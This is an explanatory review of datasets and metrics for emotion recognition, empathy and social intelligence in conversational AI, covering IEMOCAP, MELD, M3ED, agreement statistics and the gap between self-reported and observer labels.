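# Datasets for Measuring Empathy and Social Intelligence in Conversational AI

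## What the datasets measure and how they are labelled

Researchers who build conversational AI, such as chatbots, voice assistants and social robots, use collections of human conversations, stories and questions to teach these systems how people feel and how to respond to them. To make a collection useful for machine learning, someone labels it with information such as the word "sad" beside a sentence, a number for how pleasant a moment was, or a tick beside the right answer to a question. Developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, and test it by comparing its outputs with labels it has not seen. The label stands in for the feeling or skill itself, so what a good score means depends on what the label records and who supplied it.

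The best-known datasets contain acted scenes, television dialogue, conversations typed by paid workers, counselling sessions, recorded video calls or multiple-choice questions. Their modalities, or types of data, are text, audio and video. The usual unit of labelling is the utterance, one stretch of speech or writing by one speaker.

### Five things a label can record

An invented exchange helps distinguish them. Ines comes home and tells her flatmate Omar, "They gave the job to someone else. It's fine, I've got plenty on anyway." Omar knows she spent weeks preparing, and his mood sinks as he listens. He answers, "You worked so hard for that. Do you want to talk about it, or shall we just go out?"

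Emotion recognition concerns Ines alone. An annotator reads or hears what she said and picks a label such as "sad", or perhaps "neutral" if they take "it's fine" at face value. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes emotion detection, which concerns one person's state, from empathy detection, which must also account for a second person's response to that state.

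Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels and why. Omar shows it if he grasps that Ines is disappointed and is playing it down. To label it, a researcher could ask him to write down what he thinks she feels, ask Ines for her own account, and score how well the two match. Psychologists call this match empathic accuracy. In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) said they knew of no study in natural language processing that had tried this method.

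Emotional empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Omar's sinking mood is an example, and the natural label is his own rating of how he felt. His feeling need not match Ines's; he might feel protective where she feels disappointed. Lahnala and colleagues count sympathy, compassion and tenderness, which are feelings *for* someone, as forms of emotional empathy. The NewsEssay datasets, which Hasan and colleagues describe, also use people's ratings of their own feelings. Participants read news articles about harm to people or nature, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt each of six emotions, such as "sympathetic" and "tender". The average of these ratings became the empathy label.

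Expressed empathy is what a reply says or does that shows understanding or concern, regardless of what the replier feels. Here, a rater labels Omar's words and might credit him for acknowledging Ines's effort and letting her choose the evening. He may have felt much less or much more than his words suggest. Ratings of a chatbot's replies also measure expressed empathy, and they don't show what, if anything, the chatbot feels.

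Social intelligence is understanding people's intentions, reactions and relations in a social situation. Researchers usually test it with questions such as "Why does Ines mention that she is busy?" or "What will Omar probably do if she says she is tired?" The label is the answer people consider right. Social intelligence overlaps a lot with cognitive empathy, but it also covers bluffing, rank and obligation. It doesn't imply goodwill, since a con artist also needs to understand people well.

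Dataset builders often merge these things. Hasan and colleagues found that the most common labelling scheme in empathy detection is a choice between "empathic" and "not empathic", and Lahnala and colleagues found similarly vague definitions in language research. Finer schemes are workable, as in one project that Hasan and colleagues review, where researchers labelled 440 essays about simulated patient-doctor meetings with four categories: cognitive empathy, affective (emotional) empathy, helpful behaviour, or none of these.

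### Categories and ratings

An annotator can record a feeling as a word or as a number. Many word lists start with the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman treated as basic (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and add "neutral". *MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) applies this list to scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, and *M3ED* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to Chinese television drama. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) uses a longer list of 32 words, with separate entries for "afraid" and "terrified".

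Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008), in *IEMOCAP*, describe a trade-off in choosing the number of emotion categories. Annotators stop agreeing with each other if there are too many, and the labels describe the material badly if there are too few. A single word also describes mixed feelings poorly, so Zhao and colleagues let annotators choose several emotions for one utterance. In M3ED, 11% of the utterances received more than one, most often anger with disgust.

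The alternative is to rate each moment on one or more numerical scales. The most common is valence, which measures how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Activation runs from calm to excited, and some researchers add dominance, which runs from weak to strong. Busso and colleagues had evaluators rate each speaking turn from 1 to 5 on all three scales by choosing among small cartoon figures, which avoids arguments over what a word such as "frustrated" means. Other researchers collect ratings continuously. For the Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset (SEND), described in *Modeling emotion in complex stories*, Ong, Wu and colleagues (2019) had people move a slider between -1 and 1 while a video played, and a computer sampled its position every half second. The resulting curve can show a story moving from a happy beginning to a sad end.

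Category labels and numerical ratings each lose information. The label "sad" covers both mild regret and grief, so it doesn't show intensity. A valence rating of -0.6 shows intensity but could describe fear, anger or shame. Adding an activation rating only partly solves this, since fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in activation.

To compare two curves, researchers commonly use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures how closely they match in shape, level and spread. Perfect agreement gives 1 and unrelated curves give 0. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between the curves, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations and μ₁ and μ₂ their means, then

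CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Unlike ordinary correlation, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is lower when two raters' means differ. Suppose two raters' curves have the same shape, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, but one is 0.3 higher throughout. Their correlation is 1, but their CCC is 0.18 divided by 0.27, or about 0.67.

### How far annotators agree

Word labels need a different measure. The obvious one, the share of cases on which annotators agree, is misleading, because people who label at random will agree some of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators after subtracting what chance would give, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Suppose three annotators label four utterances as neutral or sad:

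| Utterance | Votes for neutral | Votes for sad | Pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Three annotators make three pairs. On utterances A and C every pair agrees, which counts as 1, and on B and D one pair in three agrees, which counts as 0.333. The average over the four utterances is the observed agreement, 0.667. For chance agreement, count how often each label occurs overall: neutral received 6 of the 12 votes and sad the other 6. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would both be neutral with probability 0.5 × 0.5 and both be sad with the same probability, which adds up to 0.5. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the most it could have been:

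κ = (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33

So annotators who agree on two pairs out of three get a kappa of only 0.33. Kappa would be lower still if one label dominated. If the votes had been 3-0, 3-0, 2-1 and 2-1, the observed agreement would again be 0.667, but neutral would hold 10 of the 12 votes, chance agreement would rise to 0.722 and kappa would fall to -0.2. This matters because neutral tends to be the largest class in real conversation data, making up 47% of the utterances in MELD and 41% in M3ED.

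Kappa also depends on which cases researchers count and how they group the labels. Busso and colleagues obtained values from 0.27 to 0.48 for the same dataset, depending on whether they included turns without a majority label and whether they merged similar emotions. Kappa values are hard to compare unless these choices are reported. Researchers also use two related measures, Cohen's kappa for two sets of labels and Krippendorff's alpha, which also works when some labels are missing.

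Many papers use a weighted F1 score to measure how well a model reproduces the labels. The F1 score for each label balances the share of the model's guesses at that label that are right against the share of true cases it finds. The weighted score averages these in proportion to how common each label is. A model can therefore miss nearly every case of rare labels such as fear or disgust and still score respectably if it handles neutral well.

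### Self-report, partner report and observer label

Ines can label her own remark (a self-report), Omar can label it (a partner report), or an outsider can label it from a recording or transcript (an observer label). On a valence scale, Ines might rate her mood at -0.7, Omar might guess -0.5, and a stranger who reads only the transcript might choose 0. These ratings differ because each person had different evidence, not because anyone misused the scale.

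Ong and colleagues describe this difference for people who tell a story to a camera. The teller knows from the start how the story ends, remembers the events and has bodily sensations that no viewer can see. Lahnala and colleagues add that the person with the feeling may convey it badly, so even a careful observer can misjudge it. A conversation partner is somewhere between the teller and an outside observer, because the partner shares history with the speaker but also has a stake in the conversation. For expressed empathy, only the partner, Ines, knows whether Omar's answer made her feel understood.

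Busso and Narayanan (2008) point out in *The expression and perception of emotions* that work on emotional speech has commonly assumed that listeners perceive approximately the emotion the speaker meant to convey. IEMOCAP allowed a direct check, because six of its actors later labelled their own improvised scenes. Their labels matched the majority label of the outside evaluators 60% of the time on average, while the evaluators' own labels matched it 79% of the time. The comparison favours the evaluators, whose votes determined the majority, but one actor matched it only 44% of the time. The actors were also more selective in assigning labels, and they knew what each scene was supposed to elicit.

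*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared self-reports with observer labels in two datasets and found less agreement in the one without acting. In IEMOCAP, which uses actors, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) between the two was 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. In MuSE, a collection of unacted monologues, it was -0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence, so observers and speakers showed almost no agreement on how calm or agitated the speakers felt. The datasets also differ in how the self-reports were collected. IEMOCAP's actors rated themselves while re-watching the recordings, whereas MuSE's speakers rated themselves directly after speaking. El-Tawil and colleagues think IEMOCAP's closer match is probably because people who watch themselves on video become, to some extent, observers.

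They then trained models on observer labels from podcasts and tested them on self-reports. The models could barely predict activation in MuSE, but they predicted valence moderately well. Valence results were far better when speakers were talking about something personally significant. An off-the-shelf language model, gpt-oss-20B, reached a CCC of 0.8 on the most significant passages in MuSE, while scores on the least significant were near zero. This is encouraging for systems that deal with serious conversations, but the same language model had assigned the significance scores, a tenth of which were checked manually for obvious errors. Human ratings of significance would make the evidence much stronger.

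Written text shows a similar gap. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Outside annotators and five language models then labelled the same posts. Cohen's kappa between the writers' labels and the outside annotators' ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race matched the writer's labels slightly better than those who did not (average F1 of 0.32 against 0.28), and the language models did better than either group, at 0.40. The writers were labelling the emotions they believed a post expressed, sometimes months after writing it, so even their labels are an imperfect record of what they felt at the time. In the customer-service dialogues of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), Krippendorff's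 alpha between participants' reports and outside annotators' labels averaged 0.21. Some participants reported annoyance where annotators saw a neutral remark.

Researchers disagree about which labels a model should learn from. Lahnala and colleagues regard first-person accounts as more accurate than third-party judgements. Ong and colleagues released both kinds of label for SEND but built their models on observers' ratings, reasoning that a computer has only outward signs to go on and that perceiving emotion from those signs is arguably its job. Observers' ratings suit a system that should react as a sensible stranger would, but they are a poor standard for mental health, where the point may be to notice that someone who says "it's fine" is not fine. If the observers took that person at their word, a model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same.

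Some labels come from a classifier rather than a person. EDOS, a set of film-subtitle dialogues, is too large for people to label by hand. *Fine-grained Emotion and Intent Learning in Movie Dialogues* (2020), which presents the corpus under its earlier name, OSED, describes training a classifier on a smaller set of human labels and using it to label the rest. The classifier's labels are best read as indirect observer labels, with its own errors added.

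### The eleven datasets side by side

Published comparison tables are a risky source for basic facts about these datasets. The table in *EmpathicStories++* (Shen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists two speakers for OMG-Empathy, and *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023) also describes two. Barros, Churamani and colleagues, who recorded the dataset, list four in *The OMG-Empathy Dataset* (2019), and *A Multimodal LSTM for Predicting Listener Empathic Responses Over Time* (2018), an entry to the competition built on the dataset, confirms that number. The error may come from the recording schedule, since each listener met two speakers in the first session. Zhao and colleagues list 7,433 utterances for IEMOCAP, but the original IEMOCAP paper counts 10,039 turns. Original papers can also be inconsistent. Barros and colleagues give the length of their recordings as 415 minutes in one place and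 480 in another. The figures for MEDIC, a set of counselling videos with 771 labelled segments and 11 hours of footage, are from Shen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source | Modalities | Language | Size | Unit and content of the label | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP (2008) | Ten actors in pairs, scripted and improvised | Text, audio, video, motion capture | English | 10,039 turns, about 12 hours | Turn: emotion word, valence, activation, dominance | Student observers; six actors for their own improvised scenes |
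| MELD (2018) | The sitcom *Friends* | Text, audio, video | English | 1,433 dialogues, 13,708 utterances | Utterance: emotion word, positive or negative tone | Three observers |
| M3ED (2022) | 56 television series | Text, audio, video | Mandarin | 990 dialogues, 24,449 utterances | Utterance: one or more emotion words | Three observers per dialogue |
| EmpatheticDialogues (2018) | Typed conversations between paid online workers | Text | English | 24,850 conversations | Conversation: one emotion word for the situation discussed | The speaker, before the conversation |
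| EDOS (2021) | Film subtitles | Text | English | 1 million dialogues | Utterance: emotion word or type of reply | Mostly a classifier trained on human labels |
| MEDIC (2023) | Counselling videos | Text, audio, video | Chinese | 771 segments, 11 hours | Segment: three empathy labels | Observers |
| SEND (2019) | People telling their own life stories to a camera | Text, audio, video | English | 193 clips, 7 hours 15 minutes | Every half second: the teller's valence | The teller, and about 20 observers per clip |
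| OMG-Empathy (2019) | Four speakers telling eight fictional stories to ten listeners | Audio, video | English | 80 videos, 7 to 8 hours | Every video frame: the listener's valence | The listener |
| CANDOR (2023) | Video calls between strangers | Text, audio, video | English | 1,656 conversations, about 850 hours | Conversation: survey answers about the call and the partner | Both speakers |
| Social-IQA (2019) | Short written situations | Text | English | About 38,000 questions | Question: the right answer | Online workers |
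| Social-IQ (2019) | Online videos of social situations | Text, audio, video | English | 1,250 videos, 7,500 questions | Question: right and wrong answers | Observers |

Most of these datasets label emotion or social knowledge, and few label empathy. IEMOCAP, MELD, M3ED and SEND record how a speaker feels or seems to feel. Social-IQA and Social-IQ record what people consider the right reading of a situation, and CANDOR records how two people experienced a call. MEDIC has the clearest label for empathy between two people. OMG-Empathy comes close to measuring emotional empathy because listeners rate their own mood, but a dull or funny story can also change that mood. EDOS partly labels empathy, since some of its labels mark a reply as consoling or encouraging.

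EmpatheticDialogues has the most misleading name of the eleven datasets. Its only label is the emotion word the speaker chose before describing a situation. Listeners were supposed to respond with empathy, but no label records whether they did.

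## Emotion labels on acted and television dialogue

Emotion recognition in conversation is the task of labelling each utterance in a dialogue with the speaker's emotion. Two of the most widely used test sets are IEMOCAP, which contains scenes performed by actors in a laboratory, and MELD, which contains scenes from *Friends*. M3ED applies MELD's approach to Chinese television drama. In all three, the speakers are performing, and models learn from labels assigned by outside observers.

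### Recording IEMOCAP

Earlier collections of acted emotion mostly contained isolated sentences or very short exchanges. Busso's group at the University of Southern California wanted whole conversations. After auditions, it chose seven professional actors and three senior drama students and recorded them in five pairs, each with one woman and one man. Each session lasted about six hours.

About half of the turns come from plays. Busso and colleagues chose three scripts from more than a hundred ten-minute plays, looking for happy, angry, sad, frustrated and neutral passages. The actors memorised them and rehearsed with a director, partly to prevent exaggeration. For the other half, the actors improvised from eight short scenarios. In one, an actor plays a passenger whose airline has lost a bag worth over $150 and will pay only $50, and the other actor plays the employee trying to calm the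 passenger down.

One actor at a time wore 53 reflective markers on the face, with more on a headband, the wrists and the hands. Eight cameras tracked the markers 120 times a second, recording facial movement in much finer detail than video software could extract at the time. The pair then performed the material again with the markers on the other actor. The setup made the performances somewhat less natural, since the actors had to stay seated about three metres apart and keep their hands away from their faces.

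The team cut the recordings into 10,039 turns with an average length of 4.5 seconds. Six students labelled the emotions, with three of them labelling each turn, and watched the scenes in order for context. They could choose one or more labels from the five target emotions and the additional options of disgust, fear, surprise, excitement and "other". A turn received a final label if one emotion had more votes than any other, which happened for 74.6% of turns. Two evaluators also rated valence, activation and dominance, and had covered about 85% of the turns when the paper appeared. They agreed more on valence (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between raters, was 0.81) than on activation or dominance (0.61 for each).

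### Why papers quote different figures for IEMOCAP

Later papers often give IEMOCAP's size as 7,433 utterances because they use only part of it. Researchers usually drop the quarter of turns without a majority label and keep six emotions: happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated. Poria and colleagues list 5,810 of the 7,433 utterances for training and 1,623 for testing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, count 7,380 utterances with the same six labels. Using the subset affects comparisons with other datasets. Poria and colleagues describe MELD as nearly twice as large as IEMOCAP, which is true of the subset, but MELD is only about 37% larger than the full set of 10,039 turns.

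Dropping the disputed turns also makes the test easier than the original conversations. The score covers only speech on which most observers agreed, but a system in ordinary use would also have to handle the rest.

Dropping disputed turns also helps explain why papers quote two different kappa values. Poria and colleagues quote 0.40, which covers only turns with a majority label. Zhao and colleagues quote 0.48, which covers the same turns after Busso's group merged happiness with excitement and combined fear, disgust and surprise into "other". Both values overstate how well people agreed across all the recordings, for which kappa was 0.27.

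### From EmotionLines to MELD

MELD grew out of *EmotionLines*, a text-only dataset of 1,000 dialogues from *Friends* scripts and 1,000 from private Facebook Messenger chats. Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2018) worried that IEMOCAP's actors might overact and that annotators watching a video might judge by face or voice without taking in the words, so they asked five crowd workers to label each utterance from the transcript. The labels still depended heavily on context. The same "Okay!" was labeled joy when Monica accepted an invitation and anger when Ross snapped at Rachel.

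Chen and colleagues labelled an utterance "non-neutral" if its five votes fell on more than two emotions, as happened with 19% of the *Friends* lines. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was about 0.34 for both the scripts and the chats.

To build MELD, Poria and colleagues used subtitle timings to find the clip for each *Friends* line. They also used the timings to find and correct some dialogues that joined scenes from different episodes. Three graduate students then relabelled every utterance using the video. Annotators working from the transcript had not agreed on an emotion for "This guy fell asleep!", but those watching the video could see Chandler's angry face and hear his raised pitch, and they labelled it anger. Utterances labelled anger rose from 772 to 1,607 and those labelled sadness from 498 to 1,002, partly because lines previously labelled "non-neutral" now needed a specific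 label.

Kappa rose from 0.34 in EmotionLines to 0.43 in MELD, which Poria and colleagues take as a sign that seeing and hearing the speakers helped. That is plausible, but the annotators also changed, from crowd workers to briefed graduate students, so video may explain only part of the gain. I put less weight on their other comparison, between 89 unresolved utterances in MELD and 2,772 in EmotionLines, because the two datasets defined "unresolved" differently. MELD counted an utterance as unresolved only if all three annotators chose different labels, while EmotionLines also counted votes of three to one to one, where one label had a clear majority. MELD omits the 89 utterances and the 11 dialogues that contained them.

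### M3ED and its higher agreement

Zhao and colleagues thought a single sitcom and ten actors offered too little variety, so they asked crowd workers to pick 15 to 25 emotional dialogues from each of 56 Chinese series, mostly family dramas, romances and soap operas. Each scene had to show two people talking for at least three rounds on a clear topic, with their faces clearly visible and their voices intelligible. Software read the subtitles from the screen, and workers corrected the text and marked who was speaking.

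Annotators had to pass an exam before they could label dialogues. Three of them labelled the utterances in each dialogue in order while watching the video, and ranked their choices if they found more than one emotion in an utterance. The final label included every emotion that at least two of the three had chosen, so a line could be labelled both angry and sad.

Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.59 and present it as higher than the values for MELD and IEMOCAP, but they calculated it after annotators had revised their labels. When agreement on a dialogue was poor, the team asked all of its annotators to review their labels and correct them if necessary. Experienced annotators also settled the 0.5% of utterances that still had no majority. This review can improve training data by removing careless mistakes, but it can also remove honest disagreement. The 0.59 therefore doesn't measure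 how well three people agree when they label emotions independently.

| Dataset | Annotators per utterance | Evidence they used | What the figure covers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionLines | Five crowd workers | Transcript | *Friends* dialogues | 0.34 |
| MELD | Three graduate students | Video and dialogue | *Friends* dialogues, labelled again | 0.43 |
| IEMOCAP | Three students | Video and dialogue | All turns | 0.27 |
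| IEMOCAP | Three students | Video and dialogue | Turns with a majority label | 0.40 |
| IEMOCAP | Three students | Video and dialogue | Turns with a majority label, similar emotions merged | 0.48 |
| M3ED | Three trained annotators | Video and dialogue | All utterances, after corrections | 0.59 |

### A program that always answers "neutral"

MELD's test set has 2,610 utterances, of which 1,256 are labeled neutral. A program that always answers "neutral" would therefore be 48% accurate.

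Its F1 score for neutral is also quite good. It finds every neutral utterance, and 48.1% of its "neutral" answers are correct, which gives

F1 for neutral = 2 × 0.481 × 1 / (0.481 + 1) = 0.65

Its F1 is 0 for the other six emotions, so its weighted F1 is 0.481 × 0.65, or 0.31. Its macro F1, the unweighted average over the seven labels, is 0.65 / 7, or 0.09.

These are the minimum scores against which any MELD result should be compared. The two averages also give different weight to improvements on rare emotions. Fear occurs in only 50 test utterances, so raising its F1 from 0 to 1 would add 0.02 to the weighted score but 0.14 to the macro score. A developer who tunes a system for weighted F1 therefore has little reason to improve its detection of fear, although fear might be the emotion that matters most to a companion or crisis service.

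### Training and test splits

A fair test should use people and situations that weren't in the model's training data. M3ED comes closest because no series appears in more than one group. It uses 38 series for training, seven for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 11 for testing. MELD divides a single sitcom by dialogue, so its six lead characters appear in both training and test data. A model can learn how Ross sounds when he is angry, or simply that certain characters often express certain emotions, and so score higher than it would on unfamiliar speakers.

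Researchers usually test on IEMOCAP's fifth session, whose two actors do not appear in the first four. But all five pairs of actors performed the same three plays, so a model tested on Session 5 has probably been trained on many of its scripted lines, spoken by other actors.

IEMOCAP also lacks an official validation set. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports that earlier studies have often chosen their best model by its test score. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations via Class-Wise Adaptive Modality Fusion* (2026) still uses Session 5 for both validation and testing, following an earlier protocol. Choosing a model by its test score inflates the result, so small differences between published IEMOCAP scores mean little.

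### What audio and video add to the words

Poria and colleagues tested MELD with DialogueRNN, a neural network that tracks each speaker's state. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.57 from text, 0.42 from audio and 0.60 from both. They left video out because several people are often on screen, and software could not reliably tell which face belonged to the speaker.

When Zhao and colleagues classified utterances from M3ED's two-person scenes without context, text scored 0.43, audio 0.41, video 0.41 and all three together 0.49. They regard the similar scores for the single channels as evidence that each channel is of good quality. The selection rules probably helped, since workers looked for emotional scenes with clear faces and voices. With the surrounding dialogue, DialogueRNN scored 0.49 on text alone and 0.52 on all three channels.

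The original IEMOCAP paper has no recognition experiments, but later experiments show that the dataset's audio is far more informative about emotion than MELD's. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained separate classifiers on the text and the audio of single utterances. Macro F1 on IEMOCAP was 0.66 for text and 0.63 for audio, compared with 0.49 and 0.28 on MELD. The MELD audio classifier had an accuracy of 50%, two points above always answering "neutral", though its macro F1 shows that it had learned something about the other emotions.

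General-purpose models show the same contrast. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), the language model Gemma3-27b, given only text, reached a macro F1 of 0.47 on MELD, while the best speech model tested scored 0.43. On IEMOCAP, Gemma3-27b scored 0.54 and the speech model Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.77. This is probably because IEMOCAP's actors performed strongly emotional scenes into good microphones in a controlled room, whereas much of the emotion in MELD's clips from *Friends* is in the script, and the audio includes audience laughter. Whether voice helps emotion recognition therefore depends heavily on which recordings a researcher picks.

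Adding video tends to improve emotion recognition less than adding audio does. In *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning* (2025), adding audio to text raised weighted F1 from 0.58 to 0.62 on MELD and from 0.66 to 0.73 on IEMOCAP. Adding video to both raised it by a further 0.02 at most. Earlier dialogue can matter more than faces. When Zhu and colleagues removed the preceding dialogue from the main component of their system, macro F1 on MELD fell by 0.06, compared with 0.02 when they removed images of the speaker's face.

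A model that accepts audio and video may not use them well. Kim and colleagues tested three openly available multimodal language models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o 2.6, on the two datasets without training them on either. They always supplied the correct transcript and up to ten earlier utterances, then added, removed or swapped the audio and video. Correct audio improved accuracy for every model on both datasets, by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, although two of the six gains were too small to rule out chance. In five of the six cases, the models were more accurate with audio and no video than with both.

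Kim and colleagues then paired the transcript with audio and video from an unrelated dialogue. In every comparison, accuracy was lower than with the correct recording. Qwen's accuracy on MELD was 61.9% with text alone, 62.8% with the correct audio and video, and 58.2% with the wrong ones. The recordings evidently affected its predictions, but the correct one raised accuracy by less than one point, while the wrong one lowered it by nearly four. A voice assistant in a noisy room with a television on could therefore lose more accuracy from unrelated sound than it gains from hearing the user.

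### Results in 2025 and 2026

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of methods from 2022 to 2026, their system, CLEAR, has the highest IEMOCAP score, with a weighted F1 of 0.77 and a macro F1 of 0.76. The best 2022 method had a weighted F1 of 0.70. CLEAR trains a vision-language model, which reads text and images, to predict the emotion labels. It then feeds that model's internal state, along with separate features from the words and voice, into a small classifier.

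DialogueLLM, a language model trained on emotional dialogue, has the highest weighted F1 on MELD in the same comparison, at 0.72. CLEAR scores 0.70, but it has the highest macro F1 among methods with reported results for every emotion. The table compares CLEAR with the always-neutral program and the DialogueRNN baseline from the original MELD paper.

| Emotion | Test utterances | F1, always "neutral" | F1, DialogueRNN with text and audio (Poria and colleagues) | F1, CLEAR (Zhu and colleagues) |
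|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,256 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Joy | 402 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Anger | 345 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Surprise | 281 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Sadness | 208 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Disgust | 68 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Weighted F1 | | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The largest gains since the first MELD experiments are in the rare emotions, though these gains barely change weighted F1. Scores for the rare emotions are still by far the lowest. *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 0.81 for neutral and 0.31 for fear. On IEMOCAP, its lowest score is 0.40 for happy, compared with 0.78 for excited. Human evaluators also often confused happy and excited.

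Multimodal language models do much worse without training on the datasets. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Qwen's best accuracy on MELD was 63%. Baichuan and MiniCPM stayed below 45% in every condition, which is worse than always answering "neutral". Their weighted F1 scores were mostly above the 0.31 that answer would get, so they did sometimes predict other emotions. Text-only language models have trouble with rare labels too. On one of the test sets in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), Qwen-32B had a weighted F1 of 0.77 but a macro F1 of 0.41. These comparisons leave out the strongest commercial models, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current AI can do.

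Models may not have much room left to improve on IEMOCAP. Busso and colleagues found that individual evaluators' labels matched the majority label 72% of the time, averaged over the emotions. CLEAR's accuracy is 77%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the evaluators chose from ten labels and CLEAR from six, while the evaluators' own votes helped decide the majority. Still, CLEAR matches the majority about as often as a person does, so further gains could come from learning the habits of the particular students who labelled the dataset rather than more about emotion.

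### The case for acted data

Critics of acted data argue, with some evidence, that performed emotion differs from real emotion. Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *Recording audio-visual emotional databases from actors*, acknowledge that recognition systems trained on acted data do significantly worse in real-life applications, where people often express several emotions at once. They also cite Ekman's finding that people can't voluntarily make certain facial movements unless they feel the corresponding emotion.

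Busso and Narayanan reply that researchers had been using actors badly. Many earlier projects asked inexperienced speakers to read a sentence "angrily" with no story around it, which actors don't train to do. With a partner, a plot and rehearsal, actors may show more natural emotion and may even start to feel it. Busso and Narayanan also cite an experiment in which people tried to tell real amusement from simulated amusement and were right only 58% of the time. The experiment covered only amusement, though, and software could rely on differences that people miss.

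The practical case seems stronger to me. Strong emotions are rare in everyday talk, at least in the records researchers can get. In Chen and colleagues' Messenger chats, 67% of messages were neutral, under 1% were angry and 0.3% (about 40 of 14,742) were fearful. In IEMOCAP's six-emotion subset, about 15% of utterances are angry. Collecting that much natural anger would take a long time, and provoking it raises ethical problems.

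Acting also lets researchers control the words, microphones and cameras. They can have different people perform the same lines, or the same line performed with different emotions, to separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. The emotions can also be clearer. In IEMOCAP, a majority of evaluators agreed on the emotion in 83% of the improvised turns, most of which came from scenarios with one target emotion per speaker, but in only 67% of the scripted turns, which came from plays that moved through several emotions. Clearer emotions help a model learn the basic patterns, but they also make the data less like ordinary conversation.

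Finally, recordings of actors are easier to share than television clips, which bring copyright problems, or private conversations, which need heavy editing. Before releasing the Messenger chats, Chen and colleagues masked names and places and hired an editor to rewrite every message from the participants' friends. IEMOCAP could be released with the actors' voices and faces, which is a large part of why so many groups have been able to test their methods on the same material.

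### Displayed emotion, felt emotion and replies

A good score on these datasets is reasonable evidence that a model can recognise displayed emotion, meaning the emotion an attentive viewer would think a speaker is expressing. The evidence is strongest for clear expressions of common emotions, in English or Mandarin, by people performing for an audience.

Emotion labels on acted and television dialogue are weak evidence about felt emotion. The characters in *Friends* are fictional, and nobody asked the cast what they felt. IEMOCAP has labels from six of its actors as well as from observers. Busso and Narayanan found that the actors chose "other" instead of a named emotion for 9.6% of their turns, against 1.4% for the observers, and wrote in words such as "irritation" and "curious". Adding any of the six actors' labels to the observers' lowered the overall agreement (kappa). Even these self-reports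 describe a performance, so they can't show whether a model would notice sadness that someone is trying to hide.

The datasets also don't record whether a reply was empathetic. In one of IEMOCAP's improvised scenarios, a person grieves for a close friend who has died of cancer, and the other actor tries to support them. The supporter's target emotion is "neutral". Evaluators label only how the supporter seems to feel, whether the reply is kind or clumsy, so a model trained on those labels can't learn from them which replies helped. MELD has the same limitation, although Poria and colleagues suggest using it to train systems that generate empathetic responses. Its labels could help such a system recognise a user's mood, but the scripted replies are poor examples to copy because sitcom writers often want the friend's answer to get a laugh.

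## Written conversations for training empathetic replies

To learn how to answer someone who is upset or excited, a model needs examples of people doing so. In 2018, chatbots learned mostly from uncurated text such as Reddit threads, where replies can be callous. Rashkin and colleagues therefore paid people to write roughly 25,000 short conversations about emotional experiences, each labeled with one of 32 emotion words. Researchers still widely use this dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, to train empathetic chatbots. EDOS labels a million dialogues from film and television subtitles with the same 32 words.

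### How workers wrote EmpatheticDialogues

Rashkin's team hired 810 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker chose an emotion word and described, in one to three sentences, a time they had felt that way. The team then paired workers for two short typed chats. In each chat one worker, the Speaker, talked about the situation they had described, and the other, the Listener, replied. The team asked Listeners to reply with empathy. The Listener saw neither the emotion word nor the description, so they had to work out the feeling from the chat.

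One Speaker chose "apprehensive" and wrote about having to phone their landlord about late rent. In the chat, the Speaker said they had a dreadful phone call to make the next day, and the Listener asked what it was about. The Speaker said they needed another week to pay and that the landlord wasn't very nice. The Listener said they had been in the same position too many times. The chat ended after the Speaker added that they didn't want the landlord to make a big deal of it.

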